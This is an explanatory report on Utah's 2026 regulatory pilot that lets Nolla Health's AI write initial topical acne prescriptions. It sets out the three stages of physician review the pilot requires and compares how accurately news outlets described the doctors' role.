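# How Utah's approval of Nolla Health's AI acne prescriptions was reported and debated

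## What did Utah approve, and when must a doctor check a prescription?

Nolla Health is a New York-based company that sells an app for treating acne. On 5 October 2026 it announced that Utah had authorised its artificial intelligence (AI) to write initial prescriptions for acne drugs. An initial prescription is a patient's first prescription of a drug for a condition. It requires a diagnosis, so the prescriber must establish that the patient has acne and how severe it is before choosing a drug. Utah's earlier prescribing pilots covered only renewals, in which an AI repeats a prescription that a clinician has already written. The acne pilot runs for one year and covers adults with mild to moderate acne.

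News outlets gave conflicting accounts of the doctors' role in the pilot. Some reported that no doctor was involved, others that doctors review the prescriptions, and some that AI was replacing doctors. The doctors' role shrinks as the pilot goes on, which makes it hard to describe in one line. Two doctors must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. After that, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a doctor reads them later, at first all of them and eventually about one in ten.

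### The company and the state office

Nolla Health is the trading name of Magic Health, Inc. and its subsidiary, Magic Health Services, LLC. In a September 2025 press release, Nolla Health advertised its acne app in more than 40 states at $59 a month, as a service combining its own AI with oversight by clinicians. The Utah version gives the AI a larger role. ABC News, in *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), put its price at $4.99 a month and reported that the company wants to spare patients the wait and cost of seeing a dermatologist.

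Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy handles the state's side of the arrangement. The legislature created the office in 2024 as part of the Department of Commerce. It studies how people and companies in the state use AI and recommends changes to the law. It also runs a programme it calls an AI Sandbox, in which a company tests a product under agreed conditions while the state watches.

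Utah does this through a regulatory mitigation agreement, a contract in which it suspends or softens named rules for one company for a limited time, on set conditions. The state code calls the time during which the relief applies the "demonstration period" (Utah Legislature, 2024). Nolla needed this relief because Utah ordinarily requires a state licence to practise medicine, as the Salt Lake City broadcaster KSL explained in *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. Zach Boyd, the director of the Office of AI Policy, told KSL that the state can let a company run a business model "kind of different from the normal regulations for a little while" and judge whether it does any good.

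Boyd's office cannot do this alone, because the head of the agency that regulates the field must also sign, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. For medicine, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing. Together they can adjust how a rule applies to one participant for a set period, but only the legislature or the agency's own rulemaking can change the rule permanently. The Office says it makes these agreements mainly to gather evidence, which should help the state decide whether and how to update a rule.

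Before signing, the Office and the Division vet each clinical proposal in several rounds. The Office first looks at what the AI would do and which rules prevent it. Practising or retired clinicians from outside the Office then assess the risks to patients and the proposed safeguards. A working group of the state's Medical Licensing Board, the body of physicians that advises on medical licences, also comments, and the company must revise its proposal in response. The Office says most applicants go through this more than once. For new applicants, it has since added a clinical and technical check by outside evaluators.

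### The terms of the agreement

The parties to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* are the Office, the Division of Professional Licensing, Magic Health, Inc. and Magic Health Services, LLC. The main text is mostly general conditions, and the specific terms are in two attachments. Schedule A sets out the relief from state rules, and Schedule B contains the company's final proposal and safety protocol.

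The agreement lasts twelve months from its "Commencement Date", the day on which the company makes the AI available to customers and notifies the Office in writing that it has done so. KSL reported that the pilot began on Monday 5 October 2026. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), an article in ASCO AI in Oncology, a news site for cancer specialists, put the launch in September but gave 5 October 2027 as the end date. The October start is better supported, because a twelve-month term ending on that date cannot have begun in September. The parties may have signed the agreement in September, before the term began, which would explain the discrepancy, but that is a guess.

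Nolla's AI could keep prescribing under the "one-year pilot" until October 2029. State law limits the initial demonstration period to twelve months, but the Office of AI Policy may grant up to two twelve-month extensions at the company's request. The Office may also end an agreement at any time and for any reason, and the company gains no right to stay in the programme.

Utah agreed that one described use of Nolla's AI is worth testing under supervision, and it will relax certain rules for the company during the test. Under the agreement, this relief "does not constitute an endorsement or approval from the State of Utah" of the company's use of AI. The state has not found that the AI prescribes well. Nolla may publicise the pilot and state facts about it, but its advertising must not imply that the state endorses the product.

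The relief is also limited to the goods and services proposed in Schedule B. If the AI prescribed a pill or treated another skin disease, the ordinary rules would apply. Every federal, state and local law that the agreement does not waive stays in force, and patients whom the AI physically harms keep their legal remedies against the company under those laws. Nolla may not sell or license patients' data, but it may give pharmacies and treating clinicians the data they need to fill a prescription or provide care.

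The rules on doctors' review are also in Schedule B, so the parties can change them during the pilot. A change needs written approval and every party's signature. The Office of AI Policy has already changed such rules in one earlier pilot, with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions. Under the original terms, Doctronic's AI would move to lighter supervision after 250 prescriptions in total. Now each group of drugs must reach 250 prescriptions before supervision of that group can ease. This change made the requirement stricter, but the same procedure could also be used to loosen one.

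### One patient's path through the app

An adult in Utah with mild acne, aged 18 or older, starts by downloading Nolla's app, Nolla Derm. The patient then verifies their identity, gives informed consent, fills out a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles, according to ABC News's summary of the company's description. KSL reported that the questions cover basic health information, including family history, and that the photographs show the face in different lighting. Nolla says it takes 10 to 15 minutes to get from the start to a treatment plan. That estimate doesn't include a doctor's review, so patients will wait longer for the drug as long as doctors must still approve each prescription in advance.

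The AI maps the skin and grades the acne from the images. The app must block the patient or pass the case to a human if the score is above 3.5 on the Investigator Global Assessment, a scale on which dermatologists usually rate acne from 0 (clear skin) to 4 (severe). Doctors normally give whole numbers, so a limit of 3.5 suggests that the app calculates fractional scores, perhaps by averaging over several images.

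Severity is only one of the grounds for exclusion. The Office of AI Policy also lists:

- patients under 18;
- nodulocystic acne, the form with deep, painful lumps under the skin;
- pregnancy and breastfeeding;
- impaired organs, and any known reason why a drug would be unsafe for the patient.

The Office calls these fixed rules "hard stops". A patient who reports a pregnancy, for example, gets no prescription from the AI, whatever the rest of the assessment shows. The rules only work if the app has the relevant information. A face scan will show a nodule, but the app has to rely on the patient's medical information for pregnancy or kidney disease, so an incomplete answer could let through someone the rule would have stopped.

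If no hard stop applies, the AI chooses from a closed list of topical drugs, which are applied to the skin. The Office names three examples: tretinoin, a relative of vitamin A that keeps pores from clogging; clindamycin, an antibiotic; and azelaic acid, which reduces both bacteria and inflammation. The AI may not order any oral acne drug, which rules out hormonal treatments and isotretinoin, a powerful drug for severe acne (long sold as Accutane) that can cause birth defects. Nolla told ASCO AI in Oncology that the AI can only select among pre-approved treatment pathways, based on the facial images and the patient's structured clinical data.

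The prescription then goes to a local pharmacy, or the patient receives the treatment directly. Either way, it carries a doctor's name, because the Office of AI Policy requires companies to send every prescription under the licence and national provider number of a human physician, who counts as the prescriber of record. This rule applies in all three stages of the pilot, including those in which the AI issues prescriptions by itself, so the doctor's name does not show that the doctor read the case before the prescription went out.

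After the patient starts treatment, the app checks in every week. Zaid Fadul, a physician and Nolla's chief medical advisor, told KSL that patients who do well carry on, while those who are not getting the results they want "get bumped up to one of our clinicians". This handover from the AI to a human clinician, called an escalation, can also happen during the first assessment. Triggers across Utah's prescribing pilots include signs that a condition is getting worse, a mismatch in the patient's identity or records, and any safety concern. Patients who need something stronger than a topical drug also go to Fadul's team, so they may still get treatment if the AI refuses to prescribe.

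Patients can also message a licensed physician through Nolla at any time at no extra cost, and the Office requires that they have free access to a telehealth consultation around the clock. This is a useful safeguard for patients who suspect that something is wrong, but it is not a check on the prescription, because no doctor looks at the case unless the patient asks.

### When a doctor must look at the prescription

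In a prior review, a doctor checks and approves an AI's prescription before it takes effect, so a mistake the doctor catches never reaches the patient. In a retrospective review, a doctor checks the prescription after the AI has issued it. The patient may have been using the drug for days by then, and the doctor can only correct the treatment from that point on. A sample review is a retrospective review of only a share of the prescriptions. It can show whether the system performs well overall, but it leaves most patients' prescriptions unchecked.

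Nolla's pilot moves from the first of these to the last in three stages.

| Stage | Patients | What a doctor must do | Minimum length | Earliest start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One: prior review | The first 100 | Two doctors approve every prescription before the patient receives it | Four weeks | 5 October 2026 |
| Two: retrospective review | Up to 500 (accounts differ on how to count them) | The AI issues the prescription; a doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | Eight weeks | 2 November 2026 |
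| Three: sample review | No figure published in news reports | A doctor reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, and every case with an escalation or a side effect | Rest of the term | 28 December 2026 |

The table follows Nolla's description of the stages, which ABC News quoted at length. The Office of AI Policy gives nearly the same account: two doctors in advance, then weekly retrospective reviews, then a monthly audit of at least 10%. ASCO AI in Oncology published a different version, with one doctor in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and a weekly sample in the third. This report relies on the version from Nolla and the state regulator because both are parties to the agreement and they agree on all three points.

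Nolla and the Office describe the two-doctor review differently, and the difference could matter. Nolla writes that two doctors review each first-stage prescription "independently", which most naturally means that neither sees the other's verdict. The Office writes of "two independent Utah-licensed physicians", which a reader could take to mean doctors with no ties to the company. ASCO AI in Oncology reported that Fadul is both Nolla's chief medical advisor and a member of the physician team that oversees the pilot. That fits the first meaning better, although a doctor on the oversight team need not be one of the two who approve a given prescription.

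The number of patients in stage two is less clear. ABC News has "up to 500 patients", ASCO AI in Oncology has the stage "covering 500 patients", and KSL reported that it would take in "the next approximately 500". By KSL's account, about 600 people would have received prescriptions by the end of stage two. If 500 is instead a running total that includes the first 100, the second stage adds only 400. The company's wording fits either count. The difference has little effect on supervision, since a doctor reviews every case in this stage, but it affects how many cases the state will have seen before it decides whether to let the AI continue with sample review.

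In stage two, a doctor who reviews cases once a week may not see a prescription until up to seven days after the AI issued it. In stage three, the wait can be about a month, and most patients' prescriptions are never reviewed. Doctors review every case with a side effect or an escalation, but only about one in ten of the rest. This makes the reviews least likely to catch errors that produce no complaint, such as a rash that the AI mistakes for acne and the patient keeps treating. A doctor would learn of such an error only through the monthly sample or a weekly check-in that picks up the lack of progress.

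In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Office answers a question about whether an AI tool will diagnose patients by saying that a licensed clinician "reviews the work before it changes anyone's care". In Nolla's pilot, that is true only of stage one. The Office then adds that pilots start under supervision and move out of it as evidence accumulates, which is closer to how the acne agreement works.

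### Moving from one stage to the next

ABC News reported, citing the company's post, that Nolla must meet safety targets at each stage and then get written approval from the state before the pilot can advance. One target is a 95% agreement rate, the share of cases in which the reviewing doctors accept the AI's recommendation. In the first stage's 100 cases, that allows up to five disagreements. Another target is that no patient has a serious adverse event, meaning a grave harm during treatment, such as one that leads to hospital care. Nolla had already reported an agreement rate above 96%, slightly higher than the target, from cases before the pilot.

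The Office of AI Policy describes the conditions a little differently. It also requires agreement of at least 95%, but adds that the AI must not have missed a single hard stop "across hundreds of cases". This second requirement can catch errors that a count of serious adverse events would miss. If the AI prescribed tretinoin to a pregnant patient and no harm followed, the pilot would have no serious adverse event to report, but the company could not advance because the AI had missed a hard stop. The phrase "hundreds of cases" does not clearly fit a first stage of 100 patients. The Office may be counting repeat prescriptions, or describing in general terms a category of pilots that also includes a physiotherapy app. Read literally, the phrase would keep Nolla in stage one beyond the first 100 prescriptions.

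Stage one began on 5 October 2026 and must last at least four weeks, so stage two could start on 2 November at the earliest. Stage two must last at least eight weeks, which puts the earliest start of stage three at 28 December. Both dates assume that enough patients sign up, that the company meets every target at the first attempt, and that the state gives its written approval without delay. Under the Office's policy, a company that misses a benchmark does not advance.

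The pilot therefore could not have reached stage three by early December 2026. On the fastest timetable, it was in the fifth week of stage two, when the AI issued prescriptions directly and a doctor reviewed all of them at least once a week. On a slower timetable, two doctors were still approving every prescription in advance. The rules required a doctor to look at each patient's case either way, but it was unclear whether that happened before or after the patient received the drug.

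Over the year-long first term, however, Nolla's fastest possible timetable would have four weeks of prior review, eight of full retrospective review and forty of sample review. With more patients joining during those forty weeks, most of the AI's patients could be in the group whose prescriptions a doctor sees only through sampling or after a problem.

The state has several ways to monitor what happens in those weeks. Nolla must send the Office a safety summary every month and a fuller report every quarter, with the agreement rate, the record of hard stops, the share of cases the AI escalated and user complaints. Outside auditors check the company's figures against de-identified records of the AI's decisions. The company must tell regulators within 24 hours of a severe adverse event, a data breach or a critical system failure. The AI must then immediately stop issuing prescriptions on its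 own, and doctors go back to reviewing every case.

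## Which news reports described the doctors' role correctly?

In a story or headline about the pilot, "without a doctor" may mean any of four things: the patient visits no doctor's office, no doctor approves the prescription in advance, no doctor ever reviews it, or no human takes part at all. The second and third are true at some stages and false at others, because doctors first review every prescription in advance, then review every case afterward, and finally review only a sample.

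| Claim | Stage one: prior review | Stage two: retrospective review | Stage three: sample review |
|---|---|---|---|
| No office visit | True | True | True |
| No prior review | False | True | True |
| No doctor's review at all | False | False | False of the pilot, but true of most patients if side effects are rare |
| No human anywhere in the process | False | False | False |

In stage one, two doctors approve each prescription, but the patient doesn't have to visit them. In ordinary telehealth, doctors also decide on treatment remotely. A report that mentions only that patients need no office visit is therefore correct at every stage, but it leaves out what is new about the pilot.

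In stage one, the AI in effect only makes a recommendation. The new element is that, from stage two onwards, its choice normally takes effect without a doctor reviewing and approving it first.

In stage three, whether a report described the doctors' role correctly depends on whether it was describing the pilot or one patient's care. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions in a month. Doctors must review at least 100 of them, so the pilot still includes review by doctors. But up to 900 patients could be using a drug that no doctor had considered for them. The real number should be lower, because doctors must also look at every case with a side effect or an escalation. Tretinoin, one of the drugs on the AI's list, often irritates the skin in the first weeks. How much lower the number is depends on whether the app counts ordinary redness and peeling as a side effect.

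Humans take part at every stage. Even in stage three, a physician is the prescriber of record, clinicians take over cases the AI escalates, and a pharmacist fills the prescription. The Hungarian technology site PCWPlus reported in *Van, ahol már AI diagnosztizálja a beteget és írja fel a gyógyszert* ("There are places where AI already diagnoses the patient and prescribes the drug") that pharmacists must be able to see that an AI issued the prescription and must have a doctor they can contact. The agreement published by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy makes Nolla "fully responsible" for monitoring the activities it covers. But the physician, clinicians and pharmacist do not necessarily check the AI's choice of drug for a given patient.

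The phrase "without any human in the chain" would therefore be wrong at any stage, but none of the headlines and summaries compared here contains it. The full headline of TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026) has the closest wording, "without direct human oversight". The word "direct" leaves room for doctors who review cases later.

### Headlines that left the doctors out

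On 6 October, the US news site The American Bazaar published *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026). The headline was one of the plainest "no doctor" headlines, but the article described a role for doctors in every phase. They would "remain in the loop" for the first 100 prescriptions and review the AI's decisions retroactively in the second phase. Once the process became "fully automated", they would still review a sample of cases.

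The headline is defensible only if "without a doctor" means without a doctor's approval in advance, and only from stage two of the pilot. It came out on the pilot's second day, when two doctors had to approve every prescription, so no patient could yet have received an acne drug from Nolla's AI without a doctor.

Sunil's account of the phases is much better, though two points could mislead. Sunil writes that the first phase covers 100 prescriptions, but Nolla and the state count 100 patients. One patient may need several prescriptions, so a limit of 100 prescriptions could end prior review after fewer than 100 people.

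The phrase "fully automated" fits how the AI issues prescriptions after stage one, but doctors' reviews continue. Engineers usually call a person "in the loop" if a system cannot act without that person's approval, and in that sense doctors do leave the loop after stage one. Sample reviews last until the end of the term, so the AI could prescribe with no human review only if the agreed terms changed.

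Sunil also drew on a Bloomberg report, but credited it only with details of how the app works. The app photographs the patient's face, collects personal information and medical history, and analyzes the acne and any excess skin oil to produce an "acne severity score". Sunil cited Nolla's press release for the doctors' role in the first phase, with a link to a Gizmodo article. Sunil's article is therefore not evidence that the words "without a doctor" came from Bloomberg.

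Similar wording appeared on Free Republic, an American discussion forum, where a user reposted a summary from the news aggregator Ground News under the headline *Utah Clears World's First Autonomous (Acne) Prescriptions without Doctors* (2026). The summary began by stating that Utah had authorised the AI to prescribe "without prior human review", but two paragraphs later it said that two physicians would approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. A forum post is poor evidence of what Utah agreed to, but this one shows that some readers saw a headline saying no doctors were involved, although the text below described their role.

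### Reports about the missing visit

KSL's article of 6 October made a narrower claim, that the AI evaluates patients and recommends treatment "without an in-person visit with a doctor", which is accurate at every stage. The list of key takeaways above the article shortens this to "without doctor visits". According to a note on the page, large language models helped to generate the takeaways and editors reviewed them, while the article itself was entirely the work of humans.

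The shorter version omits "in-person", which matters because some patients will consult one of Nolla's doctors by telehealth. "Without doctor visits" fairly describes how most patients get the prescription, but a hurried reader could take it to mean that Nolla has no doctors.

KSL's headline has the AI "prescribe", while its opening sentence has the AI "recommend". "Recommend" is the better word for stage one, when two doctors make the final decision, but "prescribe" fits better from stage two. KSL explained the change further down, where it reported Fadul's description of the stages and his remark that oversight would become less rigorous after roughly the first 600 patients. It did not give the size of the sample that doctors would then review, so readers could not tell how much the checks would weaken.

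ASCO AI in Oncology likewise wrote on 8 October that patients could get prescriptions "without an office visit". It then described all three stages and stated that the system would "autonomously issue prescriptions" in the second. Its overall account was correct in saying that doctors would first approve prescriptions in advance, then review issued prescriptions, and then review a sample. But where its details differ from Nolla's and the state's, they make the first check seem lighter and the later ones more frequent than they are.

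At least one later headline, *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (Vohnoutka, 2026), kept the distinction between a visit and a review. The health news service HealthDay published the article on 4 November.

### Reports that promised too much review

Other reports overstated the doctors' role. On 6 October, the Texas radio station KLIF carried a Dallas Express story under the headline *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026). The summary on KLIF's page ended with "Doctors must still review every case." That is true of stages one and two, but in stage three doctors may leave most cases unread.

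When the story came out, KLIF's sentence was more accurate than "without a doctor". Every prescription then needed approval from two doctors, and a doctor would have to review every case until 28 December at the earliest. But KLIF's sentence needed the words "at first", because it will be false for forty of the first term's fifty-two weeks if the pilot moves through its stages as fast as the rules allow.

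The sentence also leaves out when the review takes place. Patients who read that a doctor must review every case will probably assume this happens before they start using the drug. In stage two, that assumption would be wrong, although KLIF's sentence would still be true.

Becker's Hospital Review, a trade publication for hospital managers, described the doctors' role more cautiously. According to the summary of *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026), the AI writes prescriptions "under physician oversight", with "three stages of physician review". Both phrases are accurate for the whole pilot, because every stage includes some review by doctors. The reference to three stages also suggests that the arrangement changes over time.

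"Physician oversight" is so broad a phrase that it is hard to use incorrectly. It could describe two doctors who must approve each prescription in advance or one who reads a tenth of the prescriptions up to a month later. ASCO AI in Oncology also uses the phrase in its account of Nolla's press release, so it may have come from the company. That does not make it inaccurate, but Nolla has an interest in a description that sounds equally reassuring at every stage. To judge how closely doctors supervise the AI, readers need to know how many cases the doctors review and when.

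Four days later, Becker's published Bruce's wider overview, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (2026), which covers the Utah pilots of Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI. Its very different label, "AI physician", suggests that the software has taken over a doctor's job, which overstates the role of AI in at least three of the pilots. Doctronic's AI only handles renewals, and August AI plans to authorise routine refills. Nolla's AI does more of a doctor's work, since it assesses the patient and chooses the first treatment, but only for one condition, from a closed list of drugs and under a human physician's licence.

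The Salt Lake City television station FOX 13 reported that the state is testing whether technology can widen access to care "without replacing human medical judgement", according to the summary of *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026). Those words would fit only stage one of the acne pilot, in which doctors' judgement settles every case. In stage two the AI's judgement comes first and a doctor can correct it afterwards, and in stage three most patients may have the AI's judgement alone. But Stevens presented preserving human judgement as something the pilots are meant to test, so the summary does not promise it.

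### Reports that followed the change

PCWPlus gave one of the most complete accounts, on 6 October. It left doctors out of its headline, about an AI that diagnoses patients and prescribes drugs, but reported directly below it that two doctors must still approve the first hundred patients' prescriptions in advance. The article added that medical supervision may gradually decrease but does not end completely at any stage. That sentence avoids the errors of denying that doctors take part and of promising that they will keep reviewing every case.

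PCWPlus also gave details that shorter reports omitted, including how often doctors review cases in the second and third stages and how large the final sample must be. Its figures agree with those that Nolla and the state have published. The article explains that the state must give written permission before the lighter supervision of the later stages can begin.

How to count the patients in stage two is an open question, and PCWPlus took a position on it that other outlets did not. It described the stage as growing to at most 500 patients "in total", which would include the first 100. PCWPlus may have had a clearer source or may have interpreted an ambiguous phrase in Nolla's announcement. Under its reading, sample review could begin after 500 patients instead of about 600, if the company had met the other conditions.

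The shortest accurate description came from KPRC AM 950, a Texas radio station, whose summary of *'AI-Powered Prescriptions' Pilot Program Announced By Medical Company* (2026) refers to "phased physician oversight". The word "phased" indicates that the doctors' role changes, but a reader would need the article to learn that it shrinks. KPRC's page carries the keyword "ai-assisted", which may mean that software helped to write the text. If so, KPRC and KSL both used AI assistance, but KPRC's summary was more precise.

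ABC News did not mention the doctors' supervision in its headline, but the headline contained nothing false. ABC put the company's term "AI-powered prescriptions" in quotation marks there and described the stages in the article.

### The wording side by side

The table lists the main wordings by date and shows the stages at which each is accurate. Where a headline and its article differ, each has its own row.

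| Outlet | Date in 2026 | Wording | Stage it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becker's, Bruce | 5 October | "under physician oversight" | All three, but with no sign that review shrinks |
| FOX 13, Stevens | 5 October | "without replacing human medical judgement" | Stage one, though Stevens posed it as a question |
| The American Bazaar, Sunil, headline | 6 October | "without a doctor" | Stages two and three, and only if it means no prior review |
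| The American Bazaar, Sunil, article | 6 October | Doctors in the loop, then retroactive review, then a sample | All three, in the right order |
| KLIF, summary | 6 October | "Doctors must still review every case" | Stages one and two |
| KSL, article | 6 October | "without an in-person visit with a doctor" | All three |
| KSL, key takeaways | 6 October | "without doctor visits" | All three, if "visits" means office visits |
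| PCWPlus, article | 6 October | Supervision may decrease but never ends completely (translated) | All three |
| ABC News, headline | 7 October | "AI-powered prescriptions" | All three, with no mention of doctors |
| ASCO AI in Oncology, article | 8 October | "without an office visit" | All three |
| KPRC AM 950, summary | 8 October | "phased physician oversight" | All three |
| Becker's, Bruce, headline | 9 October | "AI physician experiment" | None, because a human remains the prescriber of record |

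These reports show how the wording varied, but they are only a selection, so they cannot establish whether more outlets left the doctors out or overstated how much the doctors would review. Counting headlines would also be unreliable, because many outlets repeated the same material and a phrase that appears on several sites may have come from a single editor. KLIF ran another publisher's story, KPRC's page is a copy of one on its parent network iHeart, and The American Bazaar relied on Bloomberg, Gizmodo and Nolla's press release.

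## Where did the headlines about AI replacing doctors come from?

Some outlets wrote that AI had taken a doctor's place. On 6 October 2026, Rob Thubron of TechSpot wrote that the pilot made Utah "the first state to replace a doctor with an AI". He did not attribute the claim to anyone. The same day, a Polish technology site ran a headline that means "AI has become a doctor", and a Turkish news channel used the same words four days later. Nolla and state officials described the pilot quite differently.

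### The headlines and the articles under them

Thubron's sentence comes from an introduction about jobs, which begins by observing that people expect medicine to be among the professions least at risk from AI. Further down, he described the doctors' reviews at every stage. He presented the replacement of doctors as a fact in the introduction, but in the last paragraph of the TechSpot article he wrote only that the pilot might begin a process of AI "taking the place of doctors", or perhaps just treating less serious conditions.

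The AI could not replace anyone in the first stage, which was under way when Thubron wrote. Two doctors had to approve each prescription for the first 100 patients, whereas an ordinary telehealth consultation needs only one. Each doctor may have spent less time per patient than usual, however.

Thubron wrote that the second stage would cover "the next 400 patients". This supports PCWPlus's reading that the limit of 500 includes the first 100 patients.

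The Polish headline comes from Geekweek Interia's *AI zostało lekarzem. Pierwszy autonomiczny system przepisywania leków* (2026), or "AI has become a doctor. The first autonomous system for prescribing drugs". A different title appears in the browser tab, ending with "Testują medycynę bez lekarza" ("They are testing medicine without a doctor"). Daniel Górecki's article is much more careful than these headlines. He writes in the first paragraph that the AI prescribes without a medic's *prior* acceptance, which is accurate from the second stage onwards. He then explains that a doctor must approve the first 100 patients' prescriptions and that the AI passes any case outside its rules to a licensed doctor. In a subheading, he adds that the algorithm cannot "invent" its own therapy.

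According to Górecki, one doctor approves the first prescriptions, reviews take place the next day in the second stage, and a weekly sample is reviewed in the third. ASCO AI in Oncology described the stages the same way two days later, but Nolla's blog post describes them differently. The two outlets may have used the same source, such as Nolla's press release, but Górecki did not name a source for these details.

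The Turkish news channel A Haber made the strongest claim. The headline of Haber's *Yapay zeka doktor oldu! ABD'de reçete dönemi başladı* (2026) means "AI has become a doctor! The prescription era has begun in the US". The summary directly below it adds that the AI can now write prescriptions without any doctor's approval or control, and the opening paragraph repeats that it may decide on treatment without a doctor's control. When the article appeared on 10 October, two doctors still had to approve every prescription.

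A Haber also quoted an unnamed "US official" who was "proud to announce" that Nolla had just received the first US approval for an AI to prescribe a patient's medicine from start to finish. This sounds more like someone at Nolla than a regulator. A state official would have had little reason to announce the news proudly for the company, since the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had signed an agreement that expressly withholds the state's "endorsement or approval". If the speaker was from Nolla, A Haber presented the company's publicity as a government statement.

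### How the story travelled

Nolla announced the pilot in a blog post on Monday 5 October, and Bloomberg published a report the same day. Much of the later coverage relied on one or the other. The table shows a connection only where a publication names its source, links to it or reproduces its text.

| Publication | Source | What shows the link |
|---|---|---|
| PCWPlus | Nolla's blog post and Utah's list of authorised pilots | Links to both |
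| ABC News | Nolla's blog post | Long quotations |
| Mid-Utah Radio and KXEL, radio stations | ABC News | Same headline and opening, with credit to ABC |
| ROCK 106.7, an iHeart station in Salt Lake City | ABC News, The Verge, AI Weekly and Nolla's blog post | Links to all four |
| TechSpot | Bloomberg | Credit and link for the face scan and severity score |
| Sunil | Bloomberg, Gizmodo and Nolla's press release | Credits and a link |
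| Responsibility2nd, on Free Republic | Ground News | Credit and link above the reposted summary |

The word "replace" has no visible source before TechSpot, but "without doctors" does, since the URL of the Bloomberg article that TechSpot links to ends in those words. News sites usually build URLs from headlines, so Bloomberg probably used the phrase in a headline on 5 October, a day before The American Bazaar published "without a doctor". Sunil read the Bloomberg report and may have taken the phrase from it, but another editor could easily have come up with it independently.

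TechSpot's "replace a doctor" is a larger claim than Bloomberg's "without doctors," which describes how a patient gets a prescription. TechSpot's phrase implies that a doctor loses work, but Thubron gave no example of this.

The stories that relied on Nolla's blog post did not claim that AI was replacing doctors. ABC News reported the company's statement that physicians would be involved in each stage, and it quoted the rules for their reviews. Its article included no comment from an independent doctor, which is a drawback of depending on a company's own text. But the post explained the stages clearly, and a reporter who quoted it at length was unlikely to conclude that doctors had been replaced.

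ABC News made a different mistake by describing Nolla, which is based in New York, as a Utah company. Its first headline, at 12:28 PM on 7 October, was "Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'", and the article began with "A Utah health care company". By 9:11 PM, ABC had changed the headline to *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) and added an editor's note correcting the company's location. The change did not concern the doctors' role, so it is not evidence that ABC withdrew a claim about AI replacing them.

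The correction did not reach every copy. Mid-Utah Radio and the Iowa station KXEL, which credited Mason Leib of ABC News, had both reprinted the ABC News text under the original headline. The iHeart item of 8 October combined the two versions, beginning with "a health care company in Utah" and placing Nolla in New York City one sentence later. Four stations, in Salt Lake City, Los Angeles, Minnesota and Texas, ran that item under the same headline, so their reports do not independently confirm what Utah agreed to.

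The headline on the Free Republic post differed sharply from the reporting it linked to. Responsibility2nd posted the link under a headline about the world's first autonomous prescriptions "without Doctors". It led to a Ground News page whose address contains the headline of FOX 13's story about widening access "without replacing human medical judgement".

### The "AI doctor" before Nolla

Journalists had been asking for months before the acne pilot whether AI would replace doctors, prompted by Doctronic's AI prescription renewals. Axios reported Utah's January approval of the Doctronic pilot under the headline *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). TechSpot's "first state" in October therefore applies only to initial prescriptions, since Utah had already let an AI renew them. When the Axios reporter tried to renew a prescription through Doctronic's site, the system refused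 the request and the reporter ended up in a video chat with a doctor.

In July the Associated Press, a news agency, distributed a story about physicians' doubts over Doctronic. The Salt Lake City public radio station KUER published it as *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026). FOX 13's wording made the AI's job sound bigger. It published the agency's reporting, by health writer Perrone (2026), as *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, and shortened the headline in the browser tab to "Is AI ready to take over?"

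Doctronic, a company in Utah's programme, also "markets itself as an AI doctor", Bressman (2026) wrote in April in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*. Robert Steinbrook, who directs health research at the consumer watchdog Public Citizen, had already objected that an AI should not be "identifying itself as an 'AI doctor'", in a statement quoted in *AI starts autonomously writing prescription refills in Utah*. The Polish and Turkish editors who wrote that AI had become a doctor were therefore repeating an idea that Doctronic had used to sell its product. However, neither article credits the company, and the phrase is simple enough that the editors could have come up with it independently.

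Nolla used different language. In a press release about its medical advisory board, co-founder and chief executive Luis Wenus described a platform on which AI and physicians' expertise "work together". This wording is also marketing, and it suits a company that needs doctors to approve its prescriptions and regulators to trust it.

### Freeing dermatologists for melanoma

Speaking to KSL, Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical advisor, asked whether a person with melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, would want dermatologists to be busy with "a lot of basic acne cases" or to concentrate on treatment that might save a life. His argument is nearly the opposite of the headlines, since the AI would take the simple cases and give doctors more time for the serious ones. Zach Boyd, the director of the Office of AI Policy, similarly said that Utah has too few health workers, long waits and high prices.

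The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* gives a similar reason for the earlier pilot. Prescription renewals make up much of the daily administrative work in healthcare, and Doctronic hoped that automating them would let doctors focus more on patient care. The argument is easier to accept for renewals because a clinician has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug. For acne, Fadul is proposing that AI make the clinical decision too.

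His argument also depends on whether the AI frees dermatologists' time and how they use it. It works if they fill the freed acne appointments with patients waiting to be seen for suspected cancer. It is weaker if the app's users would otherwise have gone to a family doctor, bought a cream without a prescription or done nothing, because treating them might help them but would not free any dermatologist's time. Fadul gave KSL no figures on this, and a pilot with only 500 or 600 patients in its first two stages is too small to change waiting times across a state.

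His example is also complicated because a dermatologist who sees a patient about acne may notice a suspicious mole during the same visit. An app that scans the face to grade acne has less chance of finding one. Moving simple cases away from dermatologists could therefore delay some cancer diagnoses, even as it gives them more time to treat known cancers.

Fadul does not deny that the AI would do work that doctors do now, and he would like it to do more. He told KSL that he hopes to lower the age limit to 13 if the data support it, and that he sees promise in radiology and in treating urinary tract infections and influenza. Each addition would take another group of routine cases from doctors. This would amount to replacing them only if too little difficult work remained to fill their days, and one acne pilot is not enough to tell whether that would happen.

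### The case for the headlines

The headlines exaggerate a real change. Nolla's AI makes a diagnosis and chooses the first treatment, which Utah ordinarily reserves for people with a medical licence. The Associated Press reported in its story on Doctronic that state and federal laws technically do not let AI programs handle prescriptions, but that Utah officials waived those requirements.

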